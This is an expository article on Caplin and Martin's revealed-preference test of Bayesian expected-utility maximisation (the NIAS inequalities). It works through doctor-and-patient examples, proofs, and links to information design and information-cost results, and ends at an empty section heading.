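# Testing whether choices under uncertainty fit Bayesian expected-utility maximisation

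## What is being tested, and with what data?

Bayesian expected-utility maximisation is the standard economic model of choice under uncertainty. A person who fits the model assigns probabilities to the relevant facts, revises them by Bayes' rule after learning something, and then takes the action with the highest average payoff under the revised probabilities. Caplin, Martin and Marx note in *Revealed Bayesian Learning* (2022) that psychologists and neuroscientists also use such models. Testing whether people choose this way is difficult because nobody else can see what they learned, believed or wanted.

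The economists Andrew Caplin and Daniel Martin devised a test that needs none of the three. The observer must know how likely each state of the world is and how often the person takes each action in each state. A system of linear inequalities built from those frequencies determines whether any Bayesian expected-utility maximiser could have made the choices.

### The model

Suppose a doctor sees many patients with the same complaint, some ill and some healthy, and decides whether to treat each one. The *state*, written ω, is the fact that affects the payoff and that the decision maker may not know, in this case whether the patient is ill. The two *actions*, written a, are treating and not treating. The *prior* μ(ω) is the probability of each state before the doctor learns anything about a particular patient. If three patients in ten are ill, then μ(ill) = 0.3 and μ(healthy) = 0.7.

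Then the doctor learns something. It may be a scan, the patient's colour, half a line in the notes, or nothing of any use. The theory puts all of this under one word, *signal*, and a signal structure is a list of how often each signal arises in each state. Suppose for the moment that the signal is a scan, which comes out cloudy for 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. Bayes' rule turns the prior and the signal into a *posterior*, the probability of a state once the signal is in. After a cloudy scan it is the share of all cloudy scans that come from ill patients:

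P(ill | cloudy) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

After a clear scan the same sum gives 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10.

The doctor's best choice depends on what the doctor wants as well as on these numbers. A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is, and the *expected utility* of an action is the average of its utilities over the states, weighted by the states' posterior probabilities. In this example, the doctor gets a utility of 1 for a right decision (treating the ill or leaving the healthy alone) and 0 for a wrong one. After a cloudy scan, treating has an expected utility of 0.63 and not treating has 0.37. After a clear scan, treating has 0.10 and not treating has 0.90. So the doctor treats the patients with cloudy scans, 38% of the total, and leaves the rest untreated.

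The utilities don't have to be 1s and 0s. In its most general form, the model allows a *state-dependent utility* u(a,ω), with a separate number for each pair of action and state, so the doctor has four. Experimenters who pay their subjects usually use a *prize utility* U(x), with one number for each prize x. If the doctor earned the same bonus for treating an ill patient as for not treating a healthy one, and cared only about the bonus, those two outcomes would have the same utility. A prize utility has fewer free numbers, which makes the model easier to refute. A *decision problem* consists of the available actions and the payoff each yields in each state.

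The hypothesis is that there exist a signal structure and a utility function under which a decision maker who updates correctly on every signal, and always takes an action with the highest expected utility, would produce the observed choices. Such a pair is called a *Bayesian rationalisation* of the data. A doctor indifferent between all outcomes could take any action and still maximise expected utility, so *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (Caplin and Martin, 2011) rules out this case by requiring that the chosen action be strictly better than some alternative at least once.

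The hypothesis is weaker than it may sound because it is an "as if" claim. The observer posits signals to explain the choices, and Caplin and Martin say outright that these signals need not describe the decision maker's actual state of mind. A doctor who has never heard of Bayes and follows a rule of thumb learned twenty years ago may still fit the hypothesis.

It is stronger because it includes rational expectations. The doctor's prior has to match the true frequency of illness, and the doctor has to know how often each signal occurs in each state. Without some such restriction the theory would rule nothing out, because an observer could explain any behaviour by inventing distorted perceptions. A doctor who sent every ill patient home, for example, might be mistaking illness for health. Caplin and Martin defend the assumption by supposing a familiar environment, in which people have learned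 by trial and error what tends to follow from each choice, though they concede that their model doesn't include this learning. The defence is much more convincing for a doctor who has treated thousands of patients and knows how they fared than for someone new to a task.

### Why ordinary choice data are not enough

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, which works if people know what they are choosing. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) gives the simplest case where this fails, in which someone takes an orange when an apple was also on offer. The choice is evidence of a taste for oranges if the person noticed the apple, but evidence of very little if they didn't. The standard record of options and choices is the same in both cases.

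Classical theory assumes perfect information, so on that theory a wrong answer on a mathematics test can only mean that the student preferred to get it wrong. Caplin (2021) points out in *Economic Data Engineering* that a student who got every answer wrong would pass the classical consistency test for rational choice perfectly. We can tell that the student didn't know the answers only because we are sure the student wanted to get them right. We don't have that certainty about choices outside the exam hall. A buyer who picks a cheap car with a poor resale value over a more expensive one with a good resale value may have weighed the trade-off carefully or may never have thought about resale.

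An ordinary record of the doctor's choices would contain only the share of patients treated, 38%. The doctor with the scan produces that figure, but so does a doctor who learns nothing about the patients and treats 38% of them at random. So would a doctor who prefers to treat healthy patients and takes some care to identify them.

### Recording the state

The observer can solve this problem by recording the state for each choice, even if the state is learned only later, for example from a biopsy. With enough cases, the observer can estimate a *choice-probability table*, P(a|ω), which gives the probability of each action in each state. Multiplying each entry by the prior gives the *joint table*, P(a,ω) = μ(ω)P(a|ω), which shows how often each action and state occur together. Data of this form are called state-dependent stochastic choice data.

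The running example uses three doctors who face the same mix of patients, 30% ill and 70% healthy. Doctor A treats 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, Doctor B treats 80% and 50%, and Doctor C treats 20% and 50%. For Doctor A, the share of all patients who are ill and treated is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the share who are healthy and treated is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The other shares are calculated the same way.

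| | Treated, ill | Treated, healthy | Untreated, ill | Untreated, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table A | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Table B | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Table C | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

In every row, the two entries for the ill add up to the prior, 0.3. The two entries for the treated add up to the overall rate of treatment, P(treat), which is 0.38 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.41 for C. Dividing each entry for an action by that action's total gives P(a,ω)/P(a), the distribution of states among the occasions on which the decision maker took that action. Caplin and Dean (2014) call this the *revealed posterior* in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*. For Doctor A, 63% of treated patients and 10% of untreated patients were ill. The figures are 41% and 15% for Doctor B, and 15% and 41% for Doctor C.

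Doctor A's two percentages are the posteriors of the doctor with the scan, and that doctor would produce Table A. But the observer arrives at the percentages without knowing there was a scan.

Doctor C knows which action he or she is about to take, and so could always take the other one instead. Switching every action in Table C would leave the share of healthy patients treated at 50% and raise the share of ill patients treated from 20% to 80%, which would give Table B. A doctor who would rather treat the ill than leave them untreated therefore cannot have been making the best possible choices in Table C, whatever the signal was. Reaching this conclusion requires the extra column of data, because the overall treatment rate of 41% is not enough to support it.

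Table B is harder to judge by eye. Treating half of the healthy may result from poor information, from a view that a missed illness is much worse than a needless treatment, or from both. Recording the state does not by itself show how much each contributed, but it does limit the combinations of tastes and information that could have produced the table. If no combination could have produced it, the hypothesis is false.

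Laboratories produce such tables routinely. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, reprint one from an experiment by Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh, who showed people a screen of 100 red and blue balls. Either 49 or 51 of the balls were red, with equal probability, and the subjects had to guess which. At the lowest of four reward levels, a right guess earned a 5% chance of a fixed sum of money. Pooled over subjects, the joint table was:

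| | 49 red balls | 51 red balls |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed 49 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Guessed 51 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

Each column adds up to 0.5, as it should, and the subjects guessed correctly 67% of the time. The table does not show how they made their guesses, for example by counting in one corner of the screen or by judging the overall tint.

Outside the laboratory, the true state is often hard to establish. In Caplin's 2021 paper, baseball umpires are the model case, because film of the game shows afterwards whether a call was right. In medicine, expert reviewers could identify many errors, but few if any public data sets contain such reviews. In criminal courts, the state may be the defendant's guilt or innocence, which is itself in dispute.

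### Where the test came from

This kind of data is much older than the test. In 1834 the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber reported that people who hold a weight in each hand and say which is heavier make many mistakes when the weights are proportionately close. Weber knew the true weights and recorded the answers, so he observed choices state by state. A mistake in such an experiment can only be a failure of perception, because nobody supposes that the subject wants to name the lighter weight. The psychophysicists who followed Weber could therefore measure perception without accounting for preferences.

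Economists have mostly attributed random choice to randomness in taste. H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak, who introduced the idea of random choice to economics in 1960, recognised that perception could also cause it. They wrote that a man who sometimes picks one object and sometimes another may have difficulty perceiving their characteristics, or may perceive them perfectly and find the two almost equally desirable. They called these causes perceptibility and desirability, and thought it important to distinguish them because a forecaster may need to predict what people will do when only one changes. They also saw that choice frequencies alone would not be enough to do this, and that economists might have to define their basic observations differently. Caplin wrote in the 2016 review that this part of their paper had "little lasting effect".

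Caplin and Martin took up the problem half a century later in a working paper of June 2011, in which they acknowledge debts to both traditions. Their central step is to separate the action from the resulting prize. An action is physical, such as clicking on the second line of a list, and the state is the "layout", which determines the prize behind each line. An observer who sees the layouts as well as the clicks can attribute some choices to misperception. Caplin and Martin proved that a Bayesian rationalisation exists exactly when some utility function satisfies the inequalities they named No Improving Action Switches.

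The 2011 version of *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* presented this largely as a theory of framing, or how the order of a list and people's experience of such lists affect what they pick. The version published in *The Economic Journal* in February 2015 has a more general emphasis. Its abstract characterises the choices of a Bayesian expected-utility maximiser as those for which no wholesale switch from one action to another would raise utility.

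### How this differs from asking people what they believe

The more direct way to study beliefs is to ask people for them, as economists have done in surveys since the 1960s and more recently in experiments. To test updating, a researcher can give people a prior and a signal of known accuracy, ask for a probability, and compare the answer with Bayes' rule, which gives 63% for a cloudy scan. This method tests updating on its own, without any assumption about how the doctor weighs a missed illness against a needless treatment. But the researcher has to know what the signal was and trust that people would act on the beliefs they report.

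Caplin and Martin infer beliefs rather than observing them directly. A draft of their paper from a month earlier, *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (May 2011), states explicitly that they neither restrict perceptions nor try to observe them. If someone judging weights is correct 90% of the time when they choose the left hand and 90% of the time when they choose the right, Caplin takes their average belief in being correct to be 90%. This inference assumes rational expectations, so the 90% is the belief the person would hold if the hypothesis were true, and no independent measurement of belief confirms it.

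The 63% posterior is also only an average. Suppose that one ill patient in five shows an unmistakable sign, and the doctor treats these patients knowing they are ill. The other patients the doctor treats have cloudy scans, and the doctor believes each of them is ill with probability 56%. These choices would also produce Table A, where 63% of treated patients are ill, even though the doctor never held a 63% belief about any patient.

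The two methods can therefore disagree about the same person. A doctor with the original scan and utilities of 1 and 0 might badly overrate the scan and say after every cloudy result that the patient is 90% likely to be ill. Asking for the doctor's beliefs would reveal the updating error, but observing the choices would not, because treating is the best action at both 63% and 90%, and the doctor still produces Table A. A second doctor with the same scan and utilities might correctly answer 63% after a cloudy scan and 10% after a clear one, but then treat the patients with clear scans and send the others home. This doctor updates correctly, but an observer who knows the utilities will find that the choices violate Caplin and Martin's inequalities, which test updating and choice together. An observer who does not know the utilities cannot reject the same choices, because they are optimal for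 someone who assigns a utility of 1 to a wrong decision and 0 to a right one.

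## Which inequalities must the choices satisfy, and why are they enough?

Suppose for now that the observer knows the doctor's utilities and only has to decide whether the choices fit them. As with Doctor C, the doctor could always have switched actions, so the observer can take all the patients the doctor treated and ask whether leaving them all untreated would have been better on average. If so, the doctor was not maximising expected utility.

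### The inequalities

The condition that Caplin and Martin named No Improving Action Switches, or NIAS, rules out every improvement of this kind. For every action a that the decision maker takes and every available alternative b, it requires

Σ_ω P(a,ω) × (u(a,ω) − u(b,ω)) ≥ 0.

The difference in brackets is the advantage of a over b in state ω, which is negative in states where b is better. The sum of these advantages, weighted by the joint table, is what the decision maker would lose on average by replacing a with b whenever a is chosen. At least one of the inequalities must be strict, which excludes the doctor who is indifferent between all outcomes.

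With a utility of 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, each inequality compares two entries in the joint table. Among treated patients, at least as many must be ill as healthy, and among untreated patients, at least as many must be healthy as ill.

| | Treated: ill and healthy | Untreated: healthy and ill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table A | 0.24 ≥ 0.14 | 0.56 ≥ 0.06 | passes |
| Table B | 0.24 < 0.35 | 0.35 ≥ 0.06 | fails |

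Doctor B makes the right decision for 59% of patients. Leaving everyone untreated would raise that to 70%, so no information could have made these choices optimal for someone with these utilities. But a doctor who thought a missed illness twice as bad as a needless treatment would pass with the same table, because 2 × 0.24 is more than 0.35 and 2 × 0.06 is less than 0.35.

The people who guessed whether a screen held 49 or 51 red balls also pass. Caplin and colleagues compare the figures within each row of their table, 0.37 with 0.20 for guesses of 49 and 0.30 with 0.13 for guesses of 51. The size of the reward makes no difference here because it multiplies both sides of each inequality.

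Dividing a NIAS inequality by P(a) puts it in terms of the revealed posterior, written P(ω|a):

Σ_ω P(ω|a) u(a,ω) ≥ Σ_ω P(ω|a) u(b,ω).

So NIAS requires each action to be the best one available at its own revealed posterior. Among the patients Doctor B treats, the probability of illness is 41%, so treating has an expected utility of 0.41 and not treating has 0.59. For Doctor A the probability is 63%, so treating is the better choice.

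With M available actions, there is one inequality for each ordered pair of an action and an alternative, which makes M(M − 1) in total: two for two actions, six for three, ninety for ten. (Caplin and Martin's 2011 paper gives the number as (M − 1)², which would be one for two actions, but their own two-action example uses two.) If the decision maker never takes some action, the inequalities for switching away from it hold automatically because every term is zero, but the inequalities for switching to it can still fail. Suppose Doctor A could also refer patients to a specialist, which is worth 0.7 whether or not the patient is ill, but never does so. Referring all the patients whom Doctor A treats would yield 0.38 × 0.7, or about 0.27, which is more than the 0.24 from treating them, so Doctor A would fail the test. The observer therefore needs to know every action available to the doctor,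 including those that never appear in the data.

The number of states affects the length of each inequality but not how many there are. In one of Caplin and Martin's examples, four lines hold prizes of $1, $2, $3 and $4 in random order. There are 24 possible orders, so 24 states, but only 12 inequalities. The person choosing can read only the top line and values money in proportion to its amount. This person takes the top line when it holds $3 or $4 and otherwise picks one of the other lines at random.

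When the person picks the top line, it yields $3.50 on average, and a lower line would have yielded about $2.17. When they pick a lower line, it yields about $2.83 on average, while the top line would have yielded $1.50 and the other lower lines the same $2.83. Six of the inequalities are therefore strict and the other six hold with equality. The person picks the top line half the time, although averaged over all occasions it is no better than any other line. This favouritism is compatible with maximising expected utility.

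### Why a Bayesian's choices always satisfy them

Caplin and Martin proved that, for a given utility function, the joint table has a Bayesian rationalisation if and only if it satisfies NIAS. The "only if" half holds because, if treating is at least as good as not treating after each of several signals, it is also at least as good on average over all those occasions.

Write π(s|ω) for the probability of signal s in state ω. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of ω after the signal is μ(ω)π(s|ω) divided by the overall probability of s. If the doctor responds to s with action a, then a must do at least as well as any alternative b at that posterior. Multiplying through by the probability of s gives

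Σ_ω μ(ω)π(s|ω) × (u(a,ω) − u(b,ω)) ≥ 0.

One such inequality holds for every signal that leads the doctor to a. Only the terms π(s|ω) differ between these inequalities, so adding the inequalities replaces π(s|ω) with its sum over these signals. That sum is P(a|ω), the probability that the doctor takes a in state ω, which the observer knows. Since μ(ω)P(a|ω) = P(a,ω), the result is the NIAS inequality for a and b. The inequality is strict if the doctor strictly preferred a to b after at least one of the signals.

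A doctor who is indifferent after some signal may toss a coin. The proof still works if we count the signal with heads and the signal with tails as two different signals.

Recall the doctor who treats some patients because of an unmistakable sign of illness and others because of a cloudy scan. With utilities of 1 and 0, the advantage of treating over not treating is the share of ill patients minus the share of healthy ones:

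| Treated because of | Ill | Healthy | Advantage of treating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmistakable sign | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Cloudy scan | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Either | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The observer has only the bottom row, but that row is the sum of the two above it. If the last entries in those two rows are not negative, the last entry in the bottom row cannot be negative either.

This half of the proof needs rational expectations. The doctor weighs the utilities by μ(ω)π(s|ω), and these weights add up to the observed table only if they are the true frequencies. A doctor who is wrong about the scan's accuracy would maximise with different weights, and adding up the resulting inequalities need not give NIAS.

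### Why the inequalities are enough

To prove the "if" half, we start with a table that satisfies NIAS and must find signals that would lead a Bayesian to produce it. Caplin and Martin use one signal for each action, and each signal arises in each state as often as its action does.

Suppose the doctor gets a card reading "treat" or "don't treat" before seeing each patient, and learns nothing else about the patient. For the cards to rationalise Table A, 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy patients must come with a "treat" card. The doctor knows these percentages and also knows that 30% of all patients are ill.

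If the doctor always follows the card, the choices reproduce the table, since 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy get treated. A "treat" card arises exactly as often in each state as the cloudy scan did, so the probability that a patient with this card is ill is again 63%, the revealed posterior for treating. The two agree for any table, because the card for action a arises with probability P(a|ω) in each state:

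μ(ω)P(a|ω) / P(a) = P(a,ω)/P(a).

We still have to check that the doctor would want to follow the card. After reading it, the doctor's belief is the revealed posterior of the action it recommends. NIAS requires each action to be best at its revealed posterior, so following the card is optimal. The cards and the utility function together are therefore a Bayesian rationalisation.

The same construction fails for Table B. A "treat" card would go to 80% of ill patients and 50% of healthy ones, so the doctor would believe that a patient with this card had a 41% chance of being ill. With utilities of 1 and 0, the doctor would do better to ignore the card. No other arrangement of signals could explain Table B either, even with more kinds of signal, because the "only if" half of the theorem shows that any signals, followed optimally, would produce a table that satisfies NIAS.

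### Why extra signals add nothing testable

A model with many signals explains no more tables than a model with one signal per action, even though real doctors respond to far more than two signals. They may treat one patient because of a scan, another because of a fever and a third because of something a nurse said.

Signals that lead to the same action can be merged without changing the choices. If several signals lead a Bayesian doctor to treat, a single "treat" card can replace them all. The doctor then knows less about each patient, but treating is still at least as good as the alternatives. It was at least as good after each original signal, and the doctor's belief after the card is a weighted average of the beliefs after those signals. The doctor therefore makes the same choices in each state, and the table does not change. Caplin and Martin prove the general case by merging all the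 states of mind that lead to the same action and showing that the action remains optimal.

A single signal per action can therefore explain any table that a more complicated set of signals can explain. An observer who has only such tables cannot tell the doctor who uses just the scan from the one who also looks for the unmistakable sign, even with data on more patients.

The theorem makes the hypothesis testable in practice because its inequalities contain only the joint table and the utilities. An observer can check them without trying any of the infinitely many possible signal structures.

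### Two actions and two prizes

Caplin and Martin first work through the smallest interesting case, in which one can draw the permitted choices on a square. Suppose someone clicks either the top or the bottom line of a list. In state g, the top line hides prize x₁ and the bottom line hides prize x₂. In state h, the prizes are swapped. Let μ be the probability of state g, let p be the probability that the person clicks the top line in state g, and let q be the probability that they click it in state h.

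Assume first that the person prefers x₁. On the occasions when the person clicks the top line, x₁ must be there at least as often as it is on the bottom:

μp ≥ (1 − μ)q.

When the person clicks the bottom line, x₁ must be at least as likely to be on the bottom as on top:

(1 − μ)(1 − q) ≥ μ(1 − p).

Let R = μ/(1 − μ), the odds that x₁ is on top. The condition for clicking the top line then becomes p ≥ q/R, and the condition for clicking the bottom line becomes

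p ≥ (R − 1)/R + q/R.

If x₁ is usually on top, R is greater than 1 and the condition for the bottom line is stricter, because a person who has no evidence should click the top line and needs evidence only to click the bottom one. If x₁ is usually on the bottom, the condition for the top line is stricter. When the two states are equally likely, both conditions reduce to p ≥ q, which becomes p > q because one inequality must be strict.

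For a person who prefers x₂, all the inequalities point the other way. An observer who doesn't know which prize the person prefers has to accept choices that fit either preference. At μ = 0.8, where R = 4, the permitted choices are those with

p ≥ 0.75 + 0.25q or p ≤ 0.25q.

On a square with q along the bottom and p up the side, these are a thin triangle in the top left corner and another in the bottom right, each covering an eighth of the square. A Bayesian who prefers one prize to the other could not make any of the choices in the band between them, which covers the remaining three-quarters.

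Someone who clicks each line half the time in both states is in the middle of this band, at p = q = 0.5, and gets each prize half the time. Always clicking the top line would yield x₁ 80% of the time, and always clicking the bottom line would yield x₂ 80% of the time, so one of these would be better whichever prize the person prefers.

A person's choices can fall in the band even when the person has good information. For example, suppose someone clicks the top line in 70% of cases when x₁ is there and never when it is not (p = 0.7, q = 0). Every click on the top line finds x₁, which suggests that the person can tell where x₁ is and wants it. But the person also clicks the bottom line in 44% of all cases, and x₁ is on top in most of those (24% of all cases, against 20% with x₁ on the bottom). The person therefore gets x₁ 76% of the time, less than the 80% available from always clicking the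 top line. With q = 0, the two figures are equal at p = 0.75, where the permitted triangle begins.

The forbidden band narrows as the two states become closer to equally likely. It covers (R − 1)/R of the square when R is greater than 1, which is three-quarters at μ = 0.8 and one-third at μ = 0.6, and it has no area at μ = 0.5. When the states are equally likely, the only choices that fail are those with p = q, where the person clicks the top line equally often in both states.

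Choices that look inconsistent can therefore pass. In another of Caplin and Martin's examples, the states are equally likely, p is 0.9 and q is 0.7. The person ends up with x₁ 90% of the time when it is on top but only 30% of the time when it is on the bottom, as if moving the prizes had reversed the preference. But when the person clicks the top line, x₁ is there 56% of the time, and when they click the bottom line, x₁ is there 75% of the time. Someone who prefers x₁ and clicks the top line unless there is fairly strong evidence that x₁ is on the bottom would behave this way.

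Several of these examples depend on whether the person could do better by always taking the same action. Caplin and Martin use the name No Improving Blind Switches for the condition that rules this out. It follows from NIAS, because adding up the NIAS inequalities for every action a, with the alternative b held fixed, shows that always taking b would be no better. With two actions the conditions are equivalent, since replacing one action with the other already means always taking the same action.

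With three or more actions, choices can fail NIAS even when no blind switch to a single action would improve them. For example, suppose there are three equally common illnesses, each of which responds only to its own drug. A doctor always recognises illness 1 and treats it correctly. Patients with illness 2 get drug 2 in 40% of cases and drug 3 in the rest, while patients with illness 3 get drug 3 in 40% of cases and drug 2 in the rest. The doctor prescribes the right drug 60% of the time, compared with 33% if everyone got the same one, so no blind switch would help. But the choices fail NIAS because 60% of the patients who get drug 2 have illness 3, and giving them all drug 3 instead would cure more of them.

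### The same inequalities in information design

Economists who study persuasion derived these inequalities in a different way, from information design problems. In these problems, one party can choose what another learns but cannot change the other's options or payoffs. For example, a regulator might decide how much a stress test reveals about a bank in order to discourage depositors from withdrawing their money.

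Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, characterised everything players might do if they have some given information and possibly more. They called these outcomes Bayes correlated equilibria. Their later survey, *Information Design* (2019), defines them using recommendations. A designer recommends actions to the players, with probabilities that may depend on the state, and the recommendation rule is *obedient* if no player would gain by choosing a different action from the one recommended.

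Suppose there is one player, who has no other information, and write σ(a|ω) for the probability that the designer recommends a in state ω. The rule is obedient if, for every action a and every alternative b,

Σ_ω μ(ω)σ(a|ω)u(a,ω) ≥ Σ_ω μ(ω)σ(a|ω)u(b,ω).

Replacing σ(a|ω) with the observed choice probability P(a|ω) and moving all terms to the left gives NIAS, because μ(ω)P(a|ω) = P(a,ω). With a single player who has no other information, the Bayes correlated equilibria are therefore the choice-probability tables that satisfy NIAS for that player's utilities. The only difference is that Bergemann and Morris do not require any of the inequalities to be strict.

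An information designer knows the utilities and wants to find out which tables are possible, whereas Caplin and Martin's observer knows the table and may have to find out whether suitable utilities exist. Linear programming can handle both problems because each inequality multiplies the table's entries by the utilities, so it is linear in one when the other is fixed.

Bergemann and Morris illustrate the designer's problem with a firm that loses 1 if it invests in a bad state and gains a smaller amount, say 0.55, if it invests in a good one. The states are equally likely, so without more information the firm stays out. A government that wants as much investment as possible should recommend investing in every good state and in 55% of the bad ones. This recommendation leaves the firm indifferent between investing and staying out, and the firm would ignore the advice if the percentage were any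 higher.

The same calculation limits how often the doctor with utilities of 1 and 0 will treat patients. A drug company that controlled everything the doctor learned and wanted to maximise sales could get the doctor to treat all the ill, who are 30% of the patients, and an equal number of the healthy. No information could therefore raise the treatment rate above 60%. Doctor B's rate of 59% is just below this limit, but a doctor with these utilities could reach 59% only by treating at least 98% of the ill, and Doctor B treats 80% of them.

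Testing the doctor's choices does not require a real designer. Bergemann and Morris distinguish the literal interpretation of information design from a metaphorical one, in which the designer is only an analyst's device for working out what people might do under different information. The cards in the proof are recommendations in this metaphorical sense. Nobody has to know whether the patient is ill to issue them, because a diagnostic test with the right error rates would generate them. In a shorter note on a depositor deciding whether to leave a bank, Bergemann and Morris (2016), *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, remark that the depositor may have information "that we do not need to describe explicitly".

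The step in Caplin and Martin's proof that replaces all signals with recommended actions is a form of what game theorists call the revelation principle. Every message leads to some action, so the message can be labelled with that action. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) calls this the "Obedience Principle", traces forms of it to work by Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges in 1986, and extends it to a single person who acts repeatedly over time.

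Finally, obedience can become a stricter test when the observer knows part of what the decision maker saw. In Bergemann and Morris's general definition, players may have information of their own, and a recommendation must be worth following given that information. Suppose the firm has its own forecast of the state, which is right 90% of the time. It must then invest in at least 72% of good states, whatever else it learns. A forecast that is right only 60% of the time adds no restriction, because it is too weak to justify investing by itself. Bergemann and Morris show that, in general, giving a player more information either shrinks the set of possible outcomes or leaves it unchanged.

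In the doctor's case, the observer should therefore apply NIAS separately to each group of patients whom the doctor could certainly tell apart. Suppose the patients treated in Table A fall into two groups. As shares of all patients, those with a fever include 0.18 ill and 0.02 healthy, and those without include 0.06 ill and 0.12 healthy. The two groups add up to the original 0.24 ill and 0.14 healthy, so the doctor passes when they are tested together. But if the doctor took every patient's temperature and the observer has the readings, the observer should test the patients without a fever separately. Two-thirds of them were healthy, so a doctor with utilities of 1 and 0 should have left them untreated.

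## When do the data refute the hypothesis if the utility function is unknown?

If the observer does not know the doctor's utilities, the data refute the hypothesis only if none of the utilities the observer allows satisfy NIAS. The result therefore depends on which utilities are allowed. Doctor C, who treats 20% of the ill and 50% of the healthy, passes if the observer allows all possible utilities, but fails if treating the ill must be a gain and treating the healthy a loss. Doctor B passes under that restriction, but fails if treating an ill patient and leaving a healthy one untreated must be worth the same.

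### Any utility at all

Suppose the doctor's utility depends on the state but not on the action, so that u(a,ω) = v(ω). The doctor may be glad when a patient turns out to be healthy, but does not care whom to treat. Every difference u(a,ω) − u(b,ω) is then zero, and every NIAS inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. This utility function therefore satisfies the inequalities for any table, with any number of actions and states, so an observer who allows it can never refute the hypothesis.

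Caplin and Martin's requirement of at least one strict inequality excludes this solution, but it also excludes a few people who do care about the outcome. Suppose 30% of patients are ill, and a doctor who learns nothing about individual patients gains 7 from treating an ill one and loses 3 from treating a healthy one. Since 0.3 × 7 = 0.7 × 3, treating and not treating have the same expected utility, and the doctor can choose by tossing a coin. This doctor is maximising expected utility, but neither inequality is strict. The case arises only when the stakes and the prior balance exactly, so excluding it matters little.

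### One strict inequality

Even with this requirement, almost every table passes. To prove it, we can build suitable utilities from the table itself. Write γ_a(ω) for the revealed posterior of action a, and set

u(a,ω) = 2γ_a(ω) − Σ_ω′ γ_a(ω′)².

This formula is the quadratic score, a standard rule for rewarding forecasters. A forecaster announces a probability for each state and receives twice the probability she gave to the state that occurs, minus the sum of the squares of all her probabilities. Her expected score is highest when she announces the probabilities she believes. Here, taking action a counts as announcing γ_a.

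Suppose the decision maker holds some belief β. Multiplying out the squares shows that the expected utility of any action b is

Σ_ω β(ω)u(b,ω) = Σ_ω β(ω)² − Σ_ω (β(ω) − γ_b(ω))².

The action with the revealed posterior closest to β is therefore the best one. If β is γ_a, the last sum is zero for action a, so a beats b by

Σ_ω (γ_a(ω) − γ_b(ω))².

This sum of squares is never negative, and it is zero only if a and b have the same revealed posterior. Each action is therefore at least as good as every other at its own revealed posterior, as NIAS requires, and strictly better than any action with a different revealed posterior.

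With two states, we can see this on a graph of expected utility against the probability of illness. Each action's expected utility is a straight line. Under the quadratic score, each line is tangent to the same U-shaped curve at that action's revealed posterior. The curve lies above each tangent except where they touch, so at each action's revealed posterior, that action's line is the highest.

For Doctor C, whose revealed posteriors are 15% ill for treating and 41% for not treating, the formula gives these utilities:

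| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | −0.46 | 0.96 |
| Don't treat | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Treating has the higher expected utility when 15% of patients are ill (0.75 against 0.61), and not treating has the higher expected utility when 41% are ill (0.52 against 0.38). Doctor C's choices therefore fit Bayesian expected-utility maximisation if the doctor prefers to treat healthy patients and not to treat ill ones. We may find that preference hard to believe, but it is consistent with both Bayes' rule and expected-utility maximisation.

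If the decision maker takes every available action at least sometimes, a table now fails only when all the revealed posteriors are the same. They must then equal the prior, because the prior is their weighted average, so the decision maker takes each action equally often in every state. With identical posteriors, replacing a with b would gain as much expected utility each time as replacing b with a would lose. If neither switch is an improvement, the decision maker must therefore be indifferent between the two actions, whatever the utilities. The table for the doctor who treats 38% of the ill and 38% of the healthy fails for this reason, but it would pass if the doctor treated 39% of the ill.

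Requiring more of the inequalities to be strict would not make the test harder to pass. The quadratic score already makes every inequality strict except those between actions with the same revealed posterior, and those must be equalities under any utilities that satisfy NIAS.

An action that the decision maker never takes changes the result, because it can supply the strict inequality on its own. Suppose the doctor who treats 38% of patients at random could also refer them to a specialist but never does. Give treating and not treating a utility of 1 in both states, and referral a utility of 0. Switching between treating and not treating then makes no difference, and switching to referral is strictly worse, so the doctor's choices pass the test. Giving every taken action a utility of 1 and every untaken action a utility of 0 works for any table with an untaken action, so no such table can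 refute the hypothesis when the utilities are unknown. When the observer knows the utilities, an untaken action can only make the test harder to pass, as referral did for Doctor A, who should have used it.

### Knowing the cost of information does not help

Lipnowski and Ravid (2022), in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, study a decision maker who chooses what to learn about the state, at a known cost. They prove that the cost alone puts no testable restriction on choices from a single set of actions. For any table that the decision maker could produce at a finite cost, there is another, as close to it as we like, that would be optimal for some utility function.

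The approximation matters in one well-known case. The most widely used cost function in this literature is based on mutual information, which measures how much a signal reveals about the state. Under this cost function, a decision maker who ever takes an action must sometimes take it in every state. A doctor who treats some ill patients but never a healthy one would break this rule, but no finite set of data could distinguish that doctor from one who follows it by treating one healthy patient in a million.

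The proof uses tangents to the cost function, and Lipnowski and Ravid trace a version of this construction to earlier work by Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and John Leahy. The quadratic score is a simple example. Suppose a signal costs the sum of the squared probabilities in the posterior it produces, minus the same sum for the prior. Subtracting this cost from the expected utility of action a at belief β leaves a constant minus Σ_ω (β(ω) − γ_a(ω))², which is highest when β equals the revealed posterior γ_a. With the strange utilities in the table above, Doctor C would therefore choose to acquire the information that the choices reveal, and would then act on it correctly.

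The result doesn't depend on indifference either. Lipnowski and Ravid assume that more information always costs more, that there are at least as many states as actions, and that the decision maker has enough freedom in what to learn. They show that nearly any feasible table is then close to one that is the *only* optimal choice for some utility function. To get a real test from one decision problem, the observer has to restrict the utilities.

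### When treating the ill is a gain and treating the healthy a loss

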